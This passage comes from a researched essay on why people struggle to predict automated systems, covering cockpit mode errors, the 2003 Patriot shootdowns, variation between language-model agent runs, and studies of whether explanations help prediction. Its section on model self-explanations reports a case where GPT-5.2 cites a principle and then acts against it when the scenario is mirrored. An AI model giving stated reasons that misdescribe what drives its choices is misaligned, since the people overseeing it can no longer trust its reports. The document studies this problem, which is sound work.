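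Pilots don't have that option. An airliner's Flight Management System, the computer that can fly a planned route automatically, has many modes and sometimes switches between them by itself. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when this system had surprised them. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. For example, if a pilot sets a rate of climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb can then change dramatically, although nobody has touched a control.

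Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the survey replied, and pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of what surprises pilots than of how often they are surprised.

Sarter and Woods then used the reports to design an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated flight, with tasks and questions that tested what they knew about the modes. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Most had no difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route.

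Just before take-off, the experimenters asked the 20 pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot has pulled them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was merely standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if the throttle stayed connected. Later, the experimenters asked how to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Only three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none.

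The pilots only described an abandoned take-off, and some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would have been ready to do this. A display in front of the pilots showed information about the active modes, whereas someone in the kitchen could not see the soil. But the pilots had to look at the display at the right moment and know what it implied, and only five of the 20 could say which two throttle indications would appear during take-off.

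Researchers call such events automation surprises. According to UNIDIR, which draws on Woods's work, they are a particular problem when the machine acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Adding modes makes the problem worse. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that supervisors of flexible systems must know more about how the system works and keep track of which mode is active.

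A mode error probably contributed to the crash of Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in January 1992. Its pilots could use the same knob to set the descent as an angle or a vertical speed. The digits 33 meant 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet a minute in the other. The approach required a descent of about 3.3 degrees, which at the aircraft's speed was roughly 800 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not be certain why, but thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or selected the wrong value. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds in four digits.

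### Learned rules and updates

A pilot can look up the modes in a manual, but no manual contains the rule that a neural network follows, because nobody wrote it. Engineers give the network examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples. Those numbers are the rule, but a user who read every one of them would still have to run the network to find out what it would do with a particular photograph.

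The examples also determine the learned rule only for the cases they cover. Many different curves can pass through the same five points on graph paper and diverge everywhere else. In the same way, a network can perform well on everything its makers tried and behave strangely on something unfamiliar. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which networks that identified ordinary images about as well as people did also identified patterns resembling television static as animals or other objects, with over 99.6 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved since then, but such errors are hard to foresee because people usually predict someone else's mistakes by considering what they would find difficult themselves, and a person would not mistake static for a cheetah.

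Machines of the same model can come to behave differently if they keep learning during use. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon that has fought in the Caucasus, where houses with certain features often contained snipers. In Sana'a, Yemen, it fires a grenade at a house with similar features and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the area would have known the house was a poor place for a sniper, because glare from a glass building spoils the view. Their lieutenant had given the same order to other weapons of this model without trouble. A soldier trained on one howitzer can operate any other of the same type, but Scherer argues that with a learning weapon she would need to know both how the model learns and what that particular unit has learned.

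Scherer's case is hypothetical, and Lundgren and Wood's point about testing suggests that an armed force could not lawfully deploy such a weapon. But software updates cause a milder form of the same problem in ordinary products. When a manufacturer updates a machine's software overnight, some of what its owner has learned about it may no longer be true, and she may not know that anything has changed.

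### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. The agent's user can see the request she typed, but the model may also receive developer instructions that she can't see, notes from earlier sessions, and the text of any pages it has retrieved.

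Chance also adds variation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word can lead to a different action, which can change the steps that follow. If an agent takes 100 steps and each has a 1 per cent chance of going differently from last time, about 37 per cent of repeat runs will be identical.

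Developers can often turn this sampling off, so that the program always picks the most likely word. Runs may still differ, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, rounding to a whole number after each addition gives 100 for (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 for 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, so the agent's output can be affected by other people's activity, which its user can't see.

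*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents vary between attempts at the same task. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

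Consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed many agents' success rates. Over the two years, the models' accuracy improved much more than their reliability.

The researchers also asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, so when they reported 80 per cent confidence, they had succeeded closer to 80 per cent of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and this doesn't help its user decide which results to check. To help with that decision, the agent needs to be more confident when it has succeeded than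 when it has failed. Newer models had generally improved at this on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the most recent had become worse.

Even a good confidence score of this kind comes too late to help a user decide whether to start the agent, though it can help her decide whether to trust the result. The tests can also make agents look less predictable than they are. Of the 50 tasks originally in the airline test, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results much better, because a confident agent that gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, and one program to run the models on each, so agents built differently may behave differently.

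### Other machines and adversaries

An agent's inputs may come from machines or people that are reacting to it. Suppose one online seller's program sets the price of a book 1 per cent below a rival's price every day, and the rival's program then sets its price 25 per cent above the first seller's. Either seller could predict her own program's price if she knew the other's price. Together the programs raise the price by almost 24 per cent a day, so a $20 book costs nearly $12,000 after 30 days.

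Something similar may have happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Government investigators concluded that one program had completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally take hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to it and to each other. Other researchers dispute this account, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre reports that the analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse. The firms had good reason to keep their programs secret from each other, so none of them could have tested the combination beforehand.

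Testing is also less informative when an adversary is looking for faults. A fault that affects one random situation in a billion may never occur by accident, but an enemy who finds it can recreate the situation every day. Enemies can also exploit correct behaviour if they know what triggers it. Commanders therefore want weapons that only their own side can predict, and UNIDIR notes that they may not want their weapons to behave too predictably. This gives armed forces a reason to add variation, which may also make the weapons harder for their own users to predict.

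### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles at them. In its semi-automatic mode a person must authorise every shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more things it could mistake for a target.

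The first aircraft was a British Tornado, whose crew died when it was shot down in March. Scharre identifies three failures. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves also failed, as it had in many exercises. The operator, who had to approve the shot, accepted the software's classification. He was relying on the software he was supposed to check, so his approval was not an independent safeguard. An Army investigation criticised the Patriot units' culture of "trusting the system without question".

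Commanders then had the launchers put on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. On 2 April, a Patriot's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile where the radar had shown one and instead hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker had picked up the aircraft.

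Interference had produced a false reading, and the mode had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The standby rule may have led the director to think there was still a decision to make after "ready", which supports UNIDIR's warning that an added safeguard can make a system harder to understand. The rule did not cause the shot, however, since the automatic system would probably have fired even sooner without it.

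The two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. But there were 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriots had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Both figures matter to a commander, because a Patriot was extremely unlikely to attack any particular friendly aircraft, but when one fired, there was a substantial chance that the engagement was a mistake.

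Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned about its automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After the shootings, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley writes, however, that specialists in his field are very good at predicting the kinds of error people will make with automation, but very weak at predicting how many errors there will be or when they will occur.

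Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the crew's formal authority. The Army had reduced training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, and its training emphasised set drills. He recommends longer training with difficult, unfamiliar cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to question it. But he is not sure what training would be adequate, because people are poor at staying alert for hours while nothing happens and then taking over within a minute. He still supports automatic modes for some purposes, such as defence against many ballistic missiles at once, where people could not keep up.

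### Is advanced AI unpredictable in principle?

Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof extends the reasoning about the strong chess program to decisions of every kind. Anyone who could accurately predict the system's decisions could also make them herself, so she would be as smart as the system, which by definition is smarter than any person. Better training and testing would not solve the problem he describes.

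The argument is strongest when someone has to predict every decision by thinking it through herself. It doesn't rule out predicting some decisions. A weak chess player can often see that her opponent will recapture a piece without being the opponent's equal. It also doesn't rule out prediction with a machine's help, such as running a copy of the system, although that might be expensive or dangerous.

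Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a given output. The theorem does not prevent engineers from proving properties of a particular program, especially if they wrote it with such proofs in mind.

Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict outcomes, such as the chess program's certain win, and that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that people who knew a superintelligent system's values might be able to predict roughly what the world would become, because the system would be good at getting what it valued.

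For effects a system isn't trying to produce, Yampolskiy's proof is a weaker argument than his observation that any goal can be reached in countless ways, most of them with unwanted side effects. He adds that in most real cases people know the goal only vaguely, and concludes that completely safe AI is impossible. That doesn't follow for a system whose every possible action would be acceptable, such as a chess program that can only move pieces, however well it plays. An agent that can send messages, spend money and write its own programs has far more possible actions, too many for anyone to check in advance.

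## How well people predict machines, and what helps

Nobody can check every action of a complicated machine in advance, so most users watch it for a while and extrapolate. Researchers measure how well this works by showing people how a system responded to some cases, asking them to predict its response to a new one, and comparing their predictions with what the system does.

### Scoring predictions

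Hase and Bansal (2020) used two forms of this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a participant studies some examples and then predicts the system's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees one input and its output, then predicts the output for a slightly altered version of that input. One of their systems was a neural network that used census records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. A counterfactual test might change a record so that the person had left school earlier, and the participant would predict the network's new output.

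The network was right about 83 per cent of the time, so a participant who was good at guessing incomes could have predicted most of its outputs without knowing anything about it. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the network was wrong in half of them. A participant who always gave the true answer would then score 50 per cent, the same as guessing at random, and would need some idea of when the network goes wrong to score higher.

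The participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. After studying 16 examples, they predicted about 70 per cent of outputs correctly in the forward test and 63 per cent in the counterfactual test. These averages include results for a second network, which labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

### How predictable a system feels

It is quicker to ask people how predictable a system seems to them. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire for this in *Perceived System Predictability*, which divides perceived predictability into three components. The epistemic component is whether users feel they have seen enough of the system to predict it. The aleatory component is whether its behaviour seems consistent to them rather than random. The effective component is whether they feel able, overall, to predict what it will do. After a year,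 the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns in a random direction at every bump might give it a high epistemic score and a low aleatory one.

The questionnaire has two statements for each component, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Users rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and the overall score is the average of the six ratings.

Schuff and colleagues started with 60 statements and cut them to 12 in two steps. Six experts rated the statements for relevance and clarity, and then 25 online workers explained what the remaining ones meant to them, which exposed ambiguous wording. Another 200 people watched an invented system sort coloured shapes into classes A and B and then rated the 12 statements. The researchers used these ratings to choose the final six. The system had five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently it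 sorted them. Scores differed clearly in six of the ten pairs of versions, and the versions in the other four pairs were more alike.

The three components correlated at about 0.9, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure one general feeling more than three separate ones, at least after such brief experience with a system.

A second study compared this feeling with people's actual predictions. The researchers showed another 200 people a working program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program handled negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each participant studied 20 examples, half of them labelled wrongly, and then predicted how the program would label new sentences. For 50 participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

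The noise made people's predictions significantly worse, but they did not find the program significantly less predictable. Participants whose explanations highlighted the important words in the text found the program more predictable than those who saw the same information in a bar chart, but their predictions were no better.

Across all 200 people, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was 0.05, which is close to zero. However, in a statistical model that included trust, time spent and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately more accurate, while people who trusted it more were less accurate. Asking people how well they can predict a program may therefore be somewhat informative, but not enough to replace testing them. There were only 25 people at each level of noise, so the study could have missed a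 small drop in perceived predictability.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice the noise because they had their own opinion of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program. People have no prior opinion about whether a blue circle belongs in class A, which may be why they noticed the shape sorter's inconsistency. The study did not test this explanation, but it would also apply to a doctor who knows what she would diagnose and assumes the software will agree.

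While developing the questionnaire, the researchers also asked 20 people what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. Some linked slight unpredictability with a better or more powerful system. One wrote that AI needs to be "just unpredictable enough", and another expected that future AI would have conscious thought and so become slightly unpredictable. This finding rests on a few written comments, and neither of the larger studies measured how powerful people thought the system was. In the second study, people who found the program more predictable tended to trust it more.

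### Showing which inputs matter

Users might predict a machine better if they are told what it responds to. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants read descriptions of New York apartments and guessed what price a simple model would predict for each. Their error was the difference between their guess and the model's prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions, but some were told that the model used two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others that it used eight. Only half of each group saw the formula.

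People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model best. Those who saw the eight-input formula predicted it worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. Knowing which inputs matter therefore seems to help when there are few enough for someone to estimate the answer in her head.

Seeing the formula also made it harder to catch a bad mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. When participants then estimated the apartment's value themselves, those who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who had not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

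The researchers suspected that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula took up too much of their attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

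Seeing the formula had little effect on people's confidence in the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were a quarter of a point more confident on a five-point scale that the model was right than people who knew only that it had eight inputs. The second experiment found no clear difference.

A neural network has no formula short enough to show anyone, so researchers have developed methods that summarise why it gave a particular output. Hase and Bansal compared five of them using 2,166 responses. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to participants' accuracy, averaged over the forward and counterfactual tests.

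| Method | What the participant saw | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The five features that mattered most, with their weights | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that almost always gives the same output | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | A few edits that would reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 | +0.3 |

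The margins of error were between about 9 and 13 points either way, so only LIME's 11-point gain on incomes was clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, the only clear effect was a 9.5-point gain from Prototype explanations in the counterfactual test. The two groupings gave 20 comparisons in all. Even if every method were useless, we would expect about one of the 20 to pass the usual statistical threshold by chance, so two successes are encouraging but not strong evidence.

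The participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had given its answer. These ratings did not indicate whether a participant's next prediction would be correct. The composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve participants' accuracy. LIME had the highest average rating for both networks, but on film reviews it added only one point to accuracy.

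### When the system explains itself

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences that users can read without training, but these explanations may not describe what produced the answers. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that they reflect genuine introspection. An inaccurate explanation could still help a user predict the model, and researchers can test directly whether it does.

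In the largest recent test, models' explanations of their answers made the models easier to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient had heart disease, and explain why. A predictor then predicted the model's answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

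A gain of 10 points means more when there is less room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible gain that the explanations achieved. If A₀ is the accuracy without explanations and A₁ the accuracy with them, this share is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Going from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, achieves a third of the possible gain. The 18 models achieved between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible gain. A model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next could not have reached 100 per cent, a problem that *From Plausible to Actionable* also raises. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation in two of the models and found that a perfect predictor could have achieved 78 per cent of the possible gain for one and 91 per cent for the other. The actual figure for both was about 35 per cent, so the variation explains only part of the shortfall.

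They also replaced each explanation with one that a different model wrote for the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when a stronger model wrote them, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

About 7 per cent of the leading models' explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

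However, the predictors in this study were five other AI models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. The participants saw how GPT-4, a model from 2023, had answered a yes-or-no question, and predicted its answer to a related one. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Considering the same question a second time may explain some of that increase, but confidence still rose out of proportion to accuracy.

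The participants' comments help explain the difference. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also answered the new question. Otherwise it could persuade participants without being relevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a plausible detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

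Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI judges, using a larger set of questions and models. The explanations raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 15 to 32 points, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people had answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to treat AI predictors as stand-ins for people. The researchers asked language models to predict how a smaller system would classify texts, half of which it had misclassified. On several sets of texts, the language models were right more than 70 per cent of the time after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the possible classes, with no information about how the smaller system behaved.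 Giving the true answer every time would have scored 50 per cent, so the language models must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the smaller system's errors, probably because the same texts were difficult for both. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

Poché and colleagues then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so the language models would have to rely on the explanations. The explanations that scored best revealed which class each label stood for. This doesn't refute the gains Mayne and colleagues measured, since they used different tasks and compared each predictor with and without explanations. Those gains show that one AI system can use another's explanations to predict it, which may be useful for automatic monitoring. Hong and Roth's small study is more relevant to whether people can do the same, and its results are less encouraging.

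### Extrapolating from a few answers

Most people who use a language model ask it a few questions and decide from the answers what else it can probably do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this reasoning. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

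For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's minds about whether it could answer the other. When it did, they reasoned much as they would about another person. If a model failed an easy question, they doubted that it could answer a hard one. This reasoning can lead to bad predictions about language models. For example, one model worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed a simple arithmetic problem.

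A more capable model can therefore serve its user worse. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. Its user reasonably assumes it can do all three, divides her questions equally among them, and gets a wrong answer a third of the time.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues gave each model a score based on

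yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability that people assign to a correct answer, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.57. When α was 99, which represents someone who uses a model only if she is at least 99 per cent sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

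At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score means that people would have given it roughly a 62 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61 per cent for Alpaca. This tiny difference between the best and worst models came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and from beliefs estimated by a statistical model fitted to the survey answers. The stronger finding is that people had little idea which questions any of the eight models would get wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but that helps a cautious user choose what to ask only if she can guess where the remaining mistakes will be.

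Recent studies suggest that people still find machines hard to predict. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and then predict its character. On average, their predictions were wrong for 11 of the 15 traits analysed. But the researchers compared the predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity, not with how it behaved in conversation, so some of the errors may reflect differences between the two scales.

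*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using AI agents for the first time. Some broke a task into steps and gave them to the agent one at a time, although it could have done the whole task. Others misunderstood when and why they would have to take over from it.

### Displays and revealing movements

A machine can also show its user what mode it is in or what it is about to do. If the display is correct and she sees it in time, she can read off the next action instead of predicting it. The pilots who had trouble with their Boeing 737-300's automatic modes had a display of the active modes, but many did not know what it implied. Showing pilots the throttle's mode helps only if they know what the throttle does in that mode. A display that showed "levers will move forward" would require less knowledge.

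It is harder to say how much such displays improve prediction. Half of Karny and colleagues' participants saw a chart of their chatbot's likely traits before they talked to it, and this significantly increased their trust in the chatbot. That extra trust was unjustified if the chart did not make their predictions more accurate, but the study could not test this because all participants made their predictions before the chart appeared.

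People can infer a robot's goal from the way it moves. In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

Suppose a robot arm is a metre away from two cups that stand 20 centimetres apart. If it reaches for one in a straight line, a quarter of the way there its hand will be only five centimetres from where it would be if it were reaching for the other. An onlooker would find it hard to tell which cup it is reaching for. If the hand first swings out to the left, it becomes clear much sooner that the arm is reaching for the left cup, although the detour would surprise someone who already knew the goal.

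In the roboticists' experiments, legible motion helped people identify the goal earlier. Anyone can name the goal once the hand has reached the cup, so the benefit is extra time, which matters to a person reaching across the same table. The method depends on the onlooker knowing the possible goals, and it can mislead her if the arm swings left for another reason, such as avoiding a vase.

### Practice and training

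The undergraduates who predicted 70 per cent of outputs after studying 16 examples did much better than chance. But Hase and Bansal did not test them before they saw any examples, so some of that success may have come from common sense about which cases are difficult for a network.

In the restaurant review study, letting people experiment with the program had no significant effect on the accuracy of their predictions, though it seems an obvious way to improve on a fixed set of examples. Schuff and colleagues let 75 participants type in any sentence they liked and see how the program labelled it. About a fifth of them never used the feature. The others could discover that the program mishandles negation only if they thought to type a negative sentence, and they may have tried sentences that it handled well instead.

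Long experience has a similar weakness, because it consists mostly of ordinary cases. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study generally handled routine tasks easily, but most, including experienced ones, left out a step when describing how to abandon a take-off, which pilots rarely have to do. Uneventful practice may also increase confidence faster than accuracy, since every ordinary flight seems to confirm the pilot's understanding of the system. This supports Hawley's advice to train Patriot crews on difficult and unfamiliar cases, although he did not measure how much such training would improve their predictions.

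### Professionals under time pressure

Most participants in these experiments were online workers, students or volunteers. They dealt with one system and one question at a time, and a wrong prediction had no consequences for them. Their scores therefore don't show how often a pilot or an air defence operator would be right.

Professionals know their equipment far better, but they have less time. In the restaurant review study, people who spent longer on their predictions were moderately more accurate, though this may only be because the more interested participants took more care. Still, the result gives no reason to expect good predictions from someone who has three seconds to act and several alarms to deal with. The apartment experiments suggest that a full explanation of how a machine works could make matters worse at such a moment, and that a short warning about the one unusual fact would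 be more useful. The designer would have to know beforehand which facts needed a warning, which was easy in those experiments, where the unusual fact concerned bathrooms.

The tests also leave out much of what makes supervision difficult. In many of them, the system is wrong half the time, so participants have good reason to look for errors. If a real system fails once in 1,000 cases, an operator who always expects it to work will be right 99.9 per cent of the time and miss every failure. A high prediction score would therefore not show whether she could recognise a failure.

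Professionals could take a better test in a simulator. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley described a method of freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the displays and asking the operator what is happening. An instructor could freeze the simulation just before the automation did something unusual, then ask the operator what the automation would do in the next ten seconds and how sure they were. Confident but wrong answers would show the instructor what to train next, and operators could not have identified those gaps by rating how predictable the system felt.

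## Why unpredictable machines make people anxious

A guest is reading on the sofa when the robot vacuum cleaner crosses the room and stops at her feet. She moves to an armchair, and a minute later it stops there too. The machine seems to be following her because its dirt sensor has detected the crumbs on her shoes.

According to one argument about the fear of autonomous machines, this case is typical. People see a will of its own in a machine they cannot predict, and find it frightening. But much of the unpredictability comes from hidden inputs, such as the crumbs, so part of the fear comes from the observer's ignorance and not from any independence in the machine. If that is right, people should become calmer as they learn what the machine responds to. In AAA Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, Matthew Conde, a spokesman for a motoring organisation,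 similarly suggests that some fears of driverless cars may quickly subside as personal experience demystifies the technology.

The word "independence" is too strong. A vacuum cleaner that follows crumbs is autonomous from the guest in Müller's sense, since it acts without her input, and this is why she can't predict it. Learning about the crumbs should convince her that the machine has no will, but the machine still won't be taking instructions from her. It is more plausible to conclude only that part of the fear reflects ignorance and not a will in the machine.

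### Seeing a mind in a machine

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports six studies of when people attribute minds to things. In one, 49 students rated how often their computer gave them trouble and how much it seemed to have a mind of its own. The two ratings were positively correlated (r = 0.52). The correlation could have other explanations, such as how well the students understood computers, so the researchers then ran experiments.

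Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she presses snooze. In the unpredictable version, it does one or the other, and she can't tell which. Each participant read about half of the gadgets in the predictable version and the other half in the unpredictable one, then rated to what extent each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, from 1 ("not at all") to 7. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

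This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and both averages are close to "not at all". The descriptions also varied the owner's control along with the gadget's predictability. The owner of the programmable Clocky can predict it because she controls it, and participants' ratings of their control fell from 5.11 to 2.85 when the gadget was unpredictable. Describing a Clocky that ran away on odd dates and jumped on even ones would have separated predictability from control, since its owner could predict it without controlling it.

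Another experiment avoided this problem. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago museum each put ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo on a computer screen. The program ignored the questions and gave its answers in random order. Some visitors received five of each answer, while others received eight of one and two of the other. On a five-point scale of how much the robot seemed to have a mind, the evenly split version scored 1.87, the mostly "yes" version 1.57 and the mostly "no" version 1.26. In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the highest and lowest scores was clear. Even the versions meant to be predictable left a lot of uncertainty, about 0.72 bits per answer compared with 1 bit for the even split.

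The best support for the argument comes from an experiment in which 63 people watched videos of a robot that was, for example, about to put dishes either in a drawer or on the counter. Some of them had to predict what it would do and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They rated how much of a mind the robot had at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for people who only watched. Since the robot behaved the same way for both groups, the difference must have come from the observers.

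Waytz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated the gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region that people use when thinking about other minds. However, that region has other functions. The participants also had to pass a quiz beforehand on which gadgets were unpredictable, so they may have guessed what the researchers expected.

None of the six studies measured fear. People found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, but they liked the random Asimo no less than the others. In the last study, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and described two of them in human terms and the other two objectively. They felt slightly better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms.

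Seeing a mind in a machine may therefore be a way of coping with unpredictability. Waytz and colleagues suggest that it gives people a sense of control and may reduce anxiety about technology. They begin with a passage from 1757 in which the philosopher David Hume explained belief in invisible powers by people's ignorance of causes and their anxiety about the future. In Hume's account, the anxiety comes before the belief. The guest may likewise have been uneasy about the vacuum cleaner before she imagined that it was following her. If so, ignorance could make people anxious directly, without their first attributing a will to the machine.

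Any comfort people get from attributing a mind to a machine may be misplaced. Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, describes a ball rolling into the road in front of a driverless car. A human driver would slow down in case a child was chasing it, and a passenger who thinks the car reasons like a human will expect it to do the same. But the software might treat the ball only as an obstacle and steer around it at full speed.

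### Dread and the unknown

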